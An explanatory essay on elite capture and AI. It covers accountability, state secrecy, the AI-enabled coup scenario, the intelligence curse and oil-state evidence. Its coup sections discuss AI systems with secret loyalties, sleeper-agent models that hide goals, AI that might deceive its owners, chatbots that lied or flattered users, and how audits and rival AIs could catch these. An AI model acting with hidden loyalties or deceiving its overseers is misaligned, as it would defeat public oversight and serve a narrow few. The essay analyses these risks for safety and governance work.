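# Democratic accountability, security secrecy and shared automation gains as safeguards against elite capture

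## What elite capture is and what the three safeguards are meant to do

Elite capture happens when a small, already powerful group takes control of an institution or resource meant to serve everyone and steers its benefits to itself. Development economists mostly use the term for village councils, welfare schemes and foreign aid, but it also fits a larger worry about artificial intelligence. Rulers and owners have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, workers to produce things and taxpayers to fund the state. This has given ordinary people some leverage, because they can refuse to cooperate, though it has never guaranteed them decent treatment. If machines could do all of this work, a small group might hold power and wealth without anyone else's cooperation.

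The risk of elite capture depends on how far AI advances. Transformative AI is AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by doing most of the work people do. The comparison is about the size of the change, not its direction. Factories put many craftsmen out of work, but they also needed huge numbers of workers, who could strike.

People who take the danger of elite capture seriously often propose three safeguards: keeping public power broad and leaders accountable, limiting what military and intelligence bodies may hide, and giving everyone a share of what automation earns. Each rests on an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

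### How capture works

Mookherjee (2023), in *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes*, describes capture as an exchange in which landlords, religious leaders or business families give local officials bribes or campaign money and receive public benefits in return. He distinguishes this from political clientelism, in which officials give benefits to ordinary households in exchange for votes. Capture takes from the poor as a group, while clientelism divides them by party loyalty. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gave Public Seminar a looser definition, in which a social system comes, over time, to respond disproportionately to its most advantaged members. This includes cases in which nobody made a deal, conspired or broke a rule.

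A study of the Indian state of Maharashtra by Anderson, Francois and Kotwal, which Mookherjee summarises, describes an example of elite capture. The government guaranteed employment to the rural poor, but large landowners discouraged poor villagers from taking it up because the scheme would have raised wages and made the villagers less dependent on them. The harm was worse where a few families held more of the land. Villagers in those places also expressed more trust in the landowners, possibly because they had nobody else to turn to in a bad year, so popular trust in an elite is weak evidence that no capture has occurred. Being needed does not always protect people either, since these landowners wanted labourers to be cheap and dependent because they needed them. AI might remove that motive for holding people down, but it would also remove their bargaining power.

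Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), put capture into a model of elections. Two parties compete for the votes of three classes: poor, middle-income and rich. Some voters in each class are informed, and vote partly on what each party's policy would do for them. Campaign spending sways the rest, and a lobby of rich citizens funds the parties according to the policies they offer. Each party then does best by choosing the policy that maximises

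βₚαₚUₚ + βₘαₘUₘ + βᵣ(αᵣ + ℓχG)Uᵣ

The subscripts stand for the poor, middle-income and rich classes. β is a class's share of the population, α is the informed share of that class, and U is the welfare its members get from the policy. Only the rich get the extra weight ℓχG, where ℓ is the fraction of rich citizens who pay into the lobby, χ is the power of campaign spending to win votes, and G is the party's chance of winning. χ increases with the number of uninformed voters. If every voter is informed, χ is zero and the formula reduces to the average welfare of the whole population.

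In this model, ignorance makes capture easier, which is why capture rises with illiteracy, poverty and inequality. The model also assumes that a party needs votes, but a group that could replace soldiers with obedient machines might not need votes. Replacing soldiers in this way is one of the risk factors for an AI-enabled coup.

### Two directions of accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can get the facts and impose consequences. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), breaks it into stages. An official must inform a "forum", such as a parliament, court or audit office, which can then question the official and pass judgement. The official may then face consequences ranging from a fine to a ruined reputation. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to examine them. Consulting the public beforehand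 does not count either, because officials give an account after they act, which is a weakness when the act cannot be reversed.

Political scientists call accountability to voters vertical, and accountability to other parts of the state, such as courts, legislatures and auditors, horizontal. In *Constraining Governments*, Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova measure both across countries and add diagonal accountability, to the media and civil society. O'Donnell (1998) doubted that elections alone could discipline the governments of new democracies, because elections happen only periodically and voters struggle to assign blame when parties are unstable and policies reverse without warning. He thought press exposure was extremely important, but that without state agencies able to investigate and punish, it might only turn people against the government or even against democracy.

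The two directions therefore depend on each other. Voters can dismiss a government, but they rely on auditors to inspect its files. Auditors, as Bovens points out, usually cannot enforce their recommendations and need parliament to press the minister.

### What would show each safeguard to be wrong

The argument for broad public power is that policy should serve more people when more people can remove their leaders. Mookherjee reports evidence on both sides. Under strong autocracy, successive Kenyan presidents favoured their own ethnic groups when allocating road projects, and this favouritism disappeared when the country became democratic. In Pakistan, long-entrenched political families did more harm after winning close races than after easy ones. The researchers attribute this to insecure incumbents handing out favours for votes. This argument for broad power would fail if electorates that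 kept a real vote still lost the benefits, or if narrow rule generally served the public just as well.

Legal limits on what military and intelligence bodies may hide are meant to bring abuse to light while somebody can still stop it. Abuse that stayed hidden despite the limits would be evidence against their effectiveness. So would abuse that surfaced only because an insider broke the law, since the limits would not have exposed it.

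Shared ownership is meant to keep people from depending on whoever controls the machines. People who can no longer live by selling their work need another source of income, and owning part of what the machines earn would give them one. The proposal responds to the fear of an "intelligence curse", in which rulers and firms that earn from AI lose their reason to invest in people, as some oil states have. The usual remedy is a public wealth fund, which invests publicly owned assets and uses the returns to pay for public services or a dividend (a regular payment to every eligible resident).

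Such a payment could itself become a means of control if officials decide who gets it. In West Bengal, according to research that Mookherjee cites, voters responded to jobs and housing they received personally but not to roads or irrigation. As political competition changed, higher officials steered more of the personal benefits to areas their own party controlled. By contrast, Brazil's Bolsa Família, a cash programme that did not work through such favours, led municipalities to spend a markedly larger share of their budgets on health and education. These cases suggest that the rule for paying matters as well as the amount, but they involve modest transfers in societies that still run on human labour, so they are limited evidence about the sums an AI economy might pay out.

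### Who may see a secret

Classification is the legal marking of government information as secret, which restricts who may see it and punishes disclosure. *Secrecy and disclosure* recounts how an executive order made American wartime classification practice permanent after the Second World War. The president, whose agencies keep most of the secrets, therefore also writes most of the rules for keeping them. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels by the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read a document, an official needs a clearance at its level, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know", which is a finding that the official's work requires that particular information. A Top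 Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file, and the most sensitive programmes have separate access lists. Hathaway (2021) stresses that millions of people make split-second decisions about how to mark documents, and that any cure for overclassification has to change what they do.

Everyone else depends on oversight proxies, the few people cleared to see secrets on the public's behalf. They include congressional committees, inspectors general (who investigate agencies from the inside), agency lawyers, and special courts such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance behind closed doors. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, also counts leakers and whistleblowers among the public's traditional stand-ins, and finds that all of them, including committees and courts, check the executive only to a limited degree. One reason is that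 the executive runs the agencies day to day, which gives it considerable influence over what its overseers learn. In a lawsuit, it can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court on national security grounds.

AI makes the proxies' work harder, according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's later book *The Double Black Box* (2025). A lawyer who reviews a military operation can ask a human planner what he took into account. It is much harder to find out which factors an algorithm used, or what data a contractor used to train it. Overseers had trouble with complicated technology even before AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and described them incorrectly to the surveillance court.

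Deeks also foresees a "double unaccountability". After a drone strike kills civilians, secrecy can already prevent outsiders from learning whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an algorithm contributed to the mistake, it is also unsettled whether its developer, trainer or user should answer for it. Much of this is a forecast, but it rests on weaknesses these institutions have already shown.

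### Thompson's dilemma and second-order publicity

Abolishing secrecy would not solve the problem, because some policies that citizens have good democratic reasons to want work only if part of them stays hidden, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson explained in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police announcing the date of an operation against a local mafia, which would lead the mafiosi to hide that day. Citizens who want the operation have to accept the secret, but the secrecy that lets the government carry out their wishes also stops them from checking whether it has done so. Thompson concluded that this conflict lies within democracy itself, and that values such as the consent of the governed provide reasons both for and against secrecy.

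His answer was second-order publicity, the principle that a secret may be justified if the rule for keeping it is itself public and open to challenge. He and Amy Gutmann had already worked out a similar test, which Sagar examines in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Under this test, a government may hide the details of a policy, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens can then decide in advance whether to accept the policy, and they can review the details once it is over. In Sagar's example, a government that wanted secret prisons could keep quiet about any particular prison, but it would first have to win approval for having secret prisons.

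The test rules out what scholars call deep secrets, whose existence citizens do not suspect. It can permit shallow ones, where people know that the government is withholding something but not what it is. Many secrets fall between the two, and Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, sorts secrets partly by how many people know that they exist. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) gives another reason to treat the two kinds differently. When a state marks a file as classified, it tells citizens to keep away from it, and they can obey or object. A restriction they have never heard of cannot guide their conduct, so on this argument it has no authority over them.

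Sagar doubts that the test can restrain a determined executive. Explaining why something must stay secret can reveal part of the secret, and only the executive, whose own conduct is in question, is in a position to judge that risk. It can refuse to give reasons, or give reasons too general to dispute. Sagar's evidence was the budget of the American intelligence agencies. Over half a century, he wrote, officials had refused repeated requests for even the most general information about it, arguing that publishing one figure would lead to demands for more. The CIA did release the totals for fiscal years 1997 and 1998, but it withheld later ones. The example was weakened further when Congress passed a law, which President Bush signed in August 2007, requiring the government to publish the total. The first figure under that law, $43.5 billion, appeared in October. A legislature can evidently overrule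 the executive's judgment of how much harm disclosure would do, at least when the secret is a single number.

The "Glomar response", in which an American agency refuses to confirm or deny that a requested document exists, is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a public rule could justify even this, if the permitted grounds for refusal can be publicly debated and there are procedural checks on their use. Only someone with access to the files can make those checks, so second-order publicity lets citizens argue about the rule but leaves them dependent on the oversight proxies to find out whether officials have followed it.

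### Four questions for any case

The safeguards are easier to test against real events if one puts the same questions to each.

The programme may have been visible to the public, to a handful of cleared overseers, or only to the people who ran it. It also matters whether everyone else knew there was something to ask about.

A vote, a strike, a court order or a company's decision not to sell can each stop a plan, but only if the plan's backers can't get around the refusal. This is the leverage that AI could weaken most directly.

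Who was paid? Besides the amount, one needs to know whether a fixed rule or somebody's discretion decided who received it.

It matters whether the arrangement can be undone, because voters, judges and auditors mostly act after the event and can correct only what they still have the power to change.

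## The AI-enabled coup scenario

A coup would take away the power to correct mistakes, because whoever staged it would control the courts, auditors and elections. In a military coup, officers seize the state by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, carry out either kind of coup, including in an established democracy.

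Their argument is conditional on AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, along with robots that can do physical work. In April 2025 they wrote that all the dangers they described depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then. They made no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power this way.

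### Why coups have needed other people

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how coups succeed and fail, drawing on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes a definition of such a game as one in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Most officers don't want to fight their own army, so they join the side they expect to win.

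This explains how very small forces have overthrown governments. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. In each case the rest of the army failed to intervene, so the soldiers did not have to defeat it. A coup therefore needs a few people to act and many others to stand aside, and it can fail if either group refuses.

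The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed because its leaders doubted their own troops. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's account, in which the plotters commanded far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's camp persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

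Orbach doubts some of Singh's wider conclusions. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Singh gave little weight to ideology or street protest. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Plotters in all these cases had to worry about what soldiers and civilians would do, whichever group matters more. An army of machines that obeyed any order from one commander would largely remove that worry.

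Plotters also need people after they have won. In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. Similarly, one explanation for why elites once extended the vote is that they needed ordinary people to fill mass armies. A regime with AI able to do most work could replace even its early supporters.

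### What each risk factor takes away

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, and each removes a different human check.

An AI workforce with a "singular loyalty" puts one leader's orders above everything else. Replacing human officials with such a workforce would remove a check on the leader, because officials can refuse orders, resign, delay or leak. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, for example, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor.

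Military AI's loyalty to a leader need not be hidden. Many heads of state formally command the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey them can seem like ordinary procedure. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that its wording would forbid one. Requiring military AI to obey both the law and its commander is also hard to specify, because it needs a rule for cases where the two conflict, or where a court and a president disagree about what the law is. War or another emergency would leave less time to work this out.

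An AI with a "secret loyalty" evades inspection by appearing to serve the army or ministry that bought it while it advances someone else's interests. The most likely culprit is the head of an AI company, who controls how the system is trained but has no legal authority to command soldiers. If AI already did most of the company's research, the executive could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no human colleague would be there to report it. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to its successor. Military inspectors might examine only the final product, using weaker AI than the company's and with limited access to the training data.

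Davidson gave AXRP several reasons why building hidden loyalties into AI models might not work. Somebody could invent a better test years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the company. Armed forces would also run hundreds of specialised systems, and making all of them secretly obey one master might be very hard while contractors and officers reviewed the designs. A president who openly demands loyalty doesn't face these technical hurdles.

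With exclusive access, a few people have AI far more capable than anyone else's, so rivals can no longer compete with them, expose them or resist them. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the possible scale with a simple division. They expect the largest AI company to have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI achieved as much with each operation as a brain does, the company could run between

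10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

human-equivalent workers. The answer spans a factor of ten thousand and depends entirely on that "if", but even the lower figure is a workforce that no private person has ever commanded without managers.

Access to advanced AI could narrow if rising costs, government centralisation or a sudden acceleration in research reduced the number of leading companies. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after AI fully automates its own development will see as much progress as three years at recent rates. Access could also narrow within a company if safety restrictions kept dangerous abilities from staff and the public while the chief executive or a senior official insisted on an exemption.

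According to the report, each year the cost of building a leading model rises about two and a half times, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold, so less wealthy groups can often catch up within a year or two. That delay would matter much more if progress accelerated as Davidson expects.

The factors also reinforce each other. An openly loyal AI workforce inside a company could build secretly loyal systems for use outside it, and exclusive access would give a leader the best advice on obtaining either.

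### Matching the safeguards to the dangers

| Safeguard | Main risk factor | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use, in contracts and in the documents that specify a model's behaviour | Loyalty to one leader | AI refuses to help with a coup, serve a party's interests or undermine oversight |
| Law-following military systems | Loyalty to one leader | Machines refuse illegal orders, and no single person directs enough of them to stage a coup |
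| Audits of models, training data and code | Secret loyalty | Independent testers find a hidden allegiance before anyone deploys the system |
| Internal security that binds executives too | Secret loyalty and exclusive access | Nobody can secretly alter a model or use a copy without safeguards |
| Shared access | Exclusive access | Legislators, auditors, employees and outsiders have comparable AI, or can at least see how leaders use theirs |
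| Several suppliers | Secret loyalty and exclusive access | One compromised company does not control most military systems |

Davidson and colleagues find a danger in every way of interpreting the AI's rules. If the AI follows what a rule's author intended, the author gains power, because he may have had intentions that nobody else can find in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly declared itself the government, but a fully deferential AI would obey it. If the AI relies on the text alone, it might act on a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Their main recommendation is to test the rules against an enormous number of strange cases before relying on them, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

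Law-following AI could also make a country too rigid. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because part of the British Empire broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that an automated army's programming would determine whom it supported in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody had chosen this deliberately. Human armies decide during the crisis, sometimes badly. If an automated army's rules are set beforehand and made public, a legislature can at least debate them.

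Auditing AI systems only when the military buys them may be too late, so auditors need access to the company's internal systems much earlier. Honest work often looks like sabotage, however, because researchers deliberately build deceptive models to learn how to detect them. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping records of such work and requiring several people to approve it, with stricter rules for projects that use a lot of computing power.

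For shared access, they propose that a company's board, many of its employees, regulators, members of several political parties, journalists and trusted foreign governments get the same strategic AI as the head of state. Where secrecy prevents this, several of these groups should be able to examine records of how the AI is used. These groups would be a larger and more varied set of oversight proxies than intelligence agencies have, and it would be harder for one official to control what all of them learn.

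Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader on the way to seizing power might remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that no one person can cancel some of them, such as technically enforced contract terms, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try to seize power. Their argument is plausible for opportunists, but much less so for someone who already controls the legislature and the contracts.

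### One guarded project or several

Shared access and multiple suppliers make sense only if it is safe for several organisations to have powerful AI, and there is a serious case that it isn't. AI that helps a legislator understand a cyberattack may also help a criminal carry one out. Competing companies have a reason to rush and neglect safety, whereas a single project would have no domestic rival and might be able to pause when continuing would be dangerous. Inspectors would also have only one set of leaders and training runs to watch.

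A reader replying to *Should there be just one western AGI project* compared developing AGI to drawing balls from an urn. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Each ball is a possible AI system, and some of these systems would turn against people. If each project drew one ball, with an independent 5 per cent risk, three projects would have a roughly 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one such system. The reader believes that destroying is easier than protecting, so one bad draw could outweigh several good ones. More projects could also make theft more likely. If spies had a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project, but only a 33 per cent chance against each of three because they had to divide their efforts, they would still succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time. The reader admitted that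 these figures were invented.

The calculation treats the risks as independent, but companies that train AI by similar methods might all fail for the same reason. In that case, three projects would be little more dangerous than one. A reply defending the original note argued that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that an unsafe system would be less worrying if powerful safe ones existed alongside it. It added that one responsible company might publish a solution that changed how everyone worked. The reader doubted that companies would give away such valuable knowledge.

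Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), are also two of the coup report's three authors, so the note is not an independent check on the coup argument. They call the overall answer very unclear but lean slightly against centralising. Pooling American computing power might widen the lead over China and allow time for a pause, but might also prompt China to pool its own. A single project could afford better security but would be a more tempting target.

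They are more confident in their conclusions about power. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct and no commercial reason to sell its best systems. It would probably also work more closely with the government. The state could require the project to share its models and forbid it to lobby, but a later government could cancel these policies. Competing companies, by contrast, have to sell good products to survive. These are strong objections to relying on a well-guarded project, because its safety depends on whoever chooses the people guarding it.

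Part of the disagreement is about what counts as centralising. The reader thought a regulator that could decide who may train which models would already be a central authority. The authors use "centralising" only for a single project that does all the initial training. The distinction matters for coups because a regulator can forbid a training run without gaining control of the AI the run would have produced. The authors also suggest an intermediate design in which one organisation does only the initial training and safety testing, while several companies adapt and sell the models.

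Neither side defended complete dispersal in the end. One author, who had become more worried about racing after further conversations, wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than it was at the time, because companies and the executive faced so few constraints. He expected several regulated projects to reduce the risk further. A project could also be international, an option that Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers, although the earlier note described the United States and China agreeing to work together as very unlikely.

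### Trust, rival systems and pretexts

Armies may hesitate to trust AI with this much power, because they are cautious buyers and a failed weapon can kill the people using it. Davidson and colleagues respond that military competition could overcome this caution and that a coup would not require a fully automated army. Distrust could even increase the risk of a coup, because commanders who don't trust a machine to judge whether an order is legal may prefer one that simply obeys, which is also what a coup leader would want.

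Filan also argued that an executive who has just built an AI that can deceive everyone else has good reason to wonder whether it is deceiving him too. Even if he were 95 per cent confident that it was not, he would face a one in twenty chance of handing the country to a machine with aims of its own. Davidson thought the company might have internal tests that could reassure it, but he accepted that the fear could deter a plotter, who would have to put the AI into military use faster than he otherwise would. It would deter only executives who take the danger seriously.

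There is good reason to hope that rival AIs will check each other when the threat is secret loyalties. Davidson proposed that two companies build their systems separately and audit each other's. He also proposed that one company's AI control a robot while the other's can shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. The arrangement fails if both companies used the same leading AI to design their products. It also does little against open loyalty to a president, because the government owns the machines and chooses the software. A rival AI could advise the opposition but could not command any drones.

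Fear of a coup could be used to justify one. A president might claim that an AI company was plotting against the state and take over its systems, or a company might reject all supervision because it expected the president to abuse it. Either could be sincere. Davidson and colleagues note that some people may seize power because they believe holding back would lead to catastrophe. One test of a proposed remedy is who would control more AI afterward. Independent audits and a second supplier divide control, while an emergency takeover transfers it from one small group to another, even when the original threat was real.

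### What supports the forecast

The scenario is a forecast, and some of its premises have much better support than others. Davidson told AXRP that the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, but he called the figure "very made up", and it is a reflection of his worry rather than a measurement. He imagined two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which gives a 16 per cent chance of both. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup.

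The evidence for secret loyalties mostly shows that AI models can be made to hide a goal. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged such deception to be crude, easy to discover and laborious to create. They were looking for a system that flexibly pursues its real master's interests in new situations, which is more demanding than a trigger that sets off one fixed response.

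The evidence on AI persuasion is weaker than it first appears. Davidson cited from memory an experiment in which AI posing as human commenters on a Reddit forum ranked among the most persuasive participants. Filan understood that the University of Zurich researchers would not publish the experiment because they had broken the forum's rules. It also tested persuasion in online debate, which is very different from outmanoeuvring a legislature.

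The evidence that owners will use AI for their own ends is more direct. Davidson said that Elon Musk had altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked. If so, one man could redirect a widely used system without anyone else's permission, though he did it too openly for this to show that a hidden loyalty would stay hidden under scrutiny.

Users have been less cautious than the objection about trust assumes. In a later comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a reader wrote that after OpenAI's o3 model appeared in 2025, several companies had released systems that plainly lied, and that many customers, himself included, switched to them because they were more capable. Complaints had some effect, since OpenAI did withdraw a version of another model that flattered its users. These customers were only choosing chatbots, however, which is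 a much smaller decision than whether to arm a robot.

The evidence that frontier AI development was concentrated in a few companies was mixed up to April 2025. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Yet more than twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the best systems with relatively little computing power. In 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military AI tested another premise, that a developer can set rules for a government customer.

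The coup report also mentions a way to gain power without a coup. A company with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country's resources and effectively governed it. The company might never break a law, in which case law-following AI would have no reason to refuse to help it, and even an army fully loyal to the constitution would have no reason to intervene. Independent suppliers could prevent the monopoly, and public ownership could spread its profits.

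## Oil states and the claim that AI wealth frees rulers from their citizens

Even without a coup, a government might stop serving its citizens because it no longer earned anything from them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Much of their evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil rather than taxes on their people's work. Political scientists have studied these states for decades, so this part of the case about AI has some data behind it.

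### From oil wells to data centres

Drago and Laine start from the premise that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and large bureaucracies, look after ordinary people because those people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting.

The argument's next premise is that most rich countries earn their revenue from many kinds of work. Their governments therefore gain from good schools, roads, honest courts and even free speech, which make people more productive and also give them more bargaining power. Companies also treat workers well when they are needed and scarce, which is why Silicon Valley firms offered programmers free meals and laundry.

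The third premise is that AI able to do most human work would resemble an oil field more than a steam engine. Steam engines made workers more productive, whereas an oil field needs a lot of capital and few workers, and makes money for a handful of owners. A government or company that earned its income from AI would get little back from educating or employing people, so by default it would stop doing so. Drago and Laine don't think a preference for human teachers would prevent this, because parents may well want them, but nobody with money would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

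Proponents of this claim expect AI wealth to free rulers from their citizens more than oil wealth does. Oil states still need people to run the army and the bureaucracy, and the prospect of declining oil income gives them a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, and it doesn't run out. One warning sign would be a change in where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

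The comparison with oil is weakest on competition, because a leading AI model can lose its value within months to a better or cheaper rival, while an oil field keeps much of its value whatever other producers do. If competition keeps pushing AI prices down, customers will get much of the benefit, and the lasting profits may go to whoever owns the chips, electricity or land.

### What a school earns the treasury

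A small calculation shows how the incentive works. Suppose a government taxes output at 30 per cent, and schooling that costs it 100 raises a worker's lifetime output by 500. The government gets back

0.30 × 500 = 150

so it gains 50 even if it cares nothing for the worker. If AI then cuts the value of that extra work to a tenth, the government gets back only

0.30 × 50 = 15

and loses 85. It will now pay for the school only if voters insist or its leaders are generous.

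The financial motive would disappear long before the value of the work fell that far. The government breaks even when the extra output is worth about 333 (100 ÷ 0.30), so a fall of one third is enough. Between 333 and 100, schooling still produces more than it costs, but the treasury loses money because most of the gain goes to the worker. Below 100, no tax rate could recover the cost of the schooling.

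The figures are invented and leave out every purpose of schooling except raising output. AI might also make teaching cheaper, and a government with large AI revenues could afford the 100 much more easily. The example therefore describes a government that has lost its motive to pay for schooling but is still able to.

Rulers with similar resource income have treated their citizens very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to how much each ruler feared a revolt.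 Drago and Laine doubt that the same fear would protect people from a state with AI surveillance and armed drones. They also point out that a ruler who buys off a threatening population can return to repression later.

### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related but broader argument that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these institutions need people's work and cooperation. The importance of this need is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

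American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. Companies mostly employ people to make things for other people. If AI took over the work, people would lose the wages that let them influence what companies make.

Kulveit and colleagues add to the argument that a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. A government that treats its population too badly risks losing the loyalty of its soldiers and police, who come from that population. It also needs people to write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems did this, the law might become too complicated for citizens to use against the state.

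Drago and Laine mostly describe owners and rulers who gain at everyone else's expense. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seek power, and even the people at the top may lose it. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge of every decision fall behind rivals that let AI decide faster. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend that money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs.

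Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today, thanks to a basic income or shares in companies, but have little say over what the economy produces or what the government does. Shared ownership would be a good remedy for the first but a poor one for the second.

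*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That is a big assumption, because people losing their incomes would have a strong reason to interrupt it and, for some years, would still have the votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect corporate influence and competition between countries to defeat such attempts. They may be right, but their argument gives no way to estimate which would happen faster. They also admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping people's gradual loss of power.

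### Oil and democracy across countries

Both arguments use rentier states as evidence that governments drift away from citizens they don't need. The idea came largely from specialists on the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian, so the region alone could not show whether oil was responsible. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries around the world between 1971 and 1997. He scored each on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated this equation:

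Regimeₜ = a + b₁Oilₜ₋₅ + b₂Mineralsₜ₋₅ + b₃log(Income)ₜ₋₅ + b₄Islam + b₅OECD + b₆Regimeₜ₋₅ + year effects

Oil and Minerals are the values of oil and mineral exports as percentages of GDP. The subscript t−5 means that Ross used figures from five years earlier, which makes it less likely that he mistook an effect for a cause. The remaining terms control for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of industrialised countries, how democratic the country already was, and worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War.

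The estimate for b₁ was about −0.035. A country that depended on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were around 45 per cent of GDP, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. The effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people, and most of the money goes to them rather than directly to the state.

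Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect on democracy. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales tended to be more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Allowing for government spending, which can buy loyalty, reduced it by 7 per cent, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Taxation therefore seems to explain only a fairly small part of the effect. The link between taxation and democracy also disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier.

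Ross reported a more serious problem in a footnote. When he used fixed effects, a method that in practice compares each country with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Oil countries might have differed from others in some lasting way, such as their colonial history, that the equation left out.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) pressed this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data from 1800 to 2006. With fixed effects for 163 countries, they found that higher oil income went with more democracy. They also plotted the history of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in eight and with more in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

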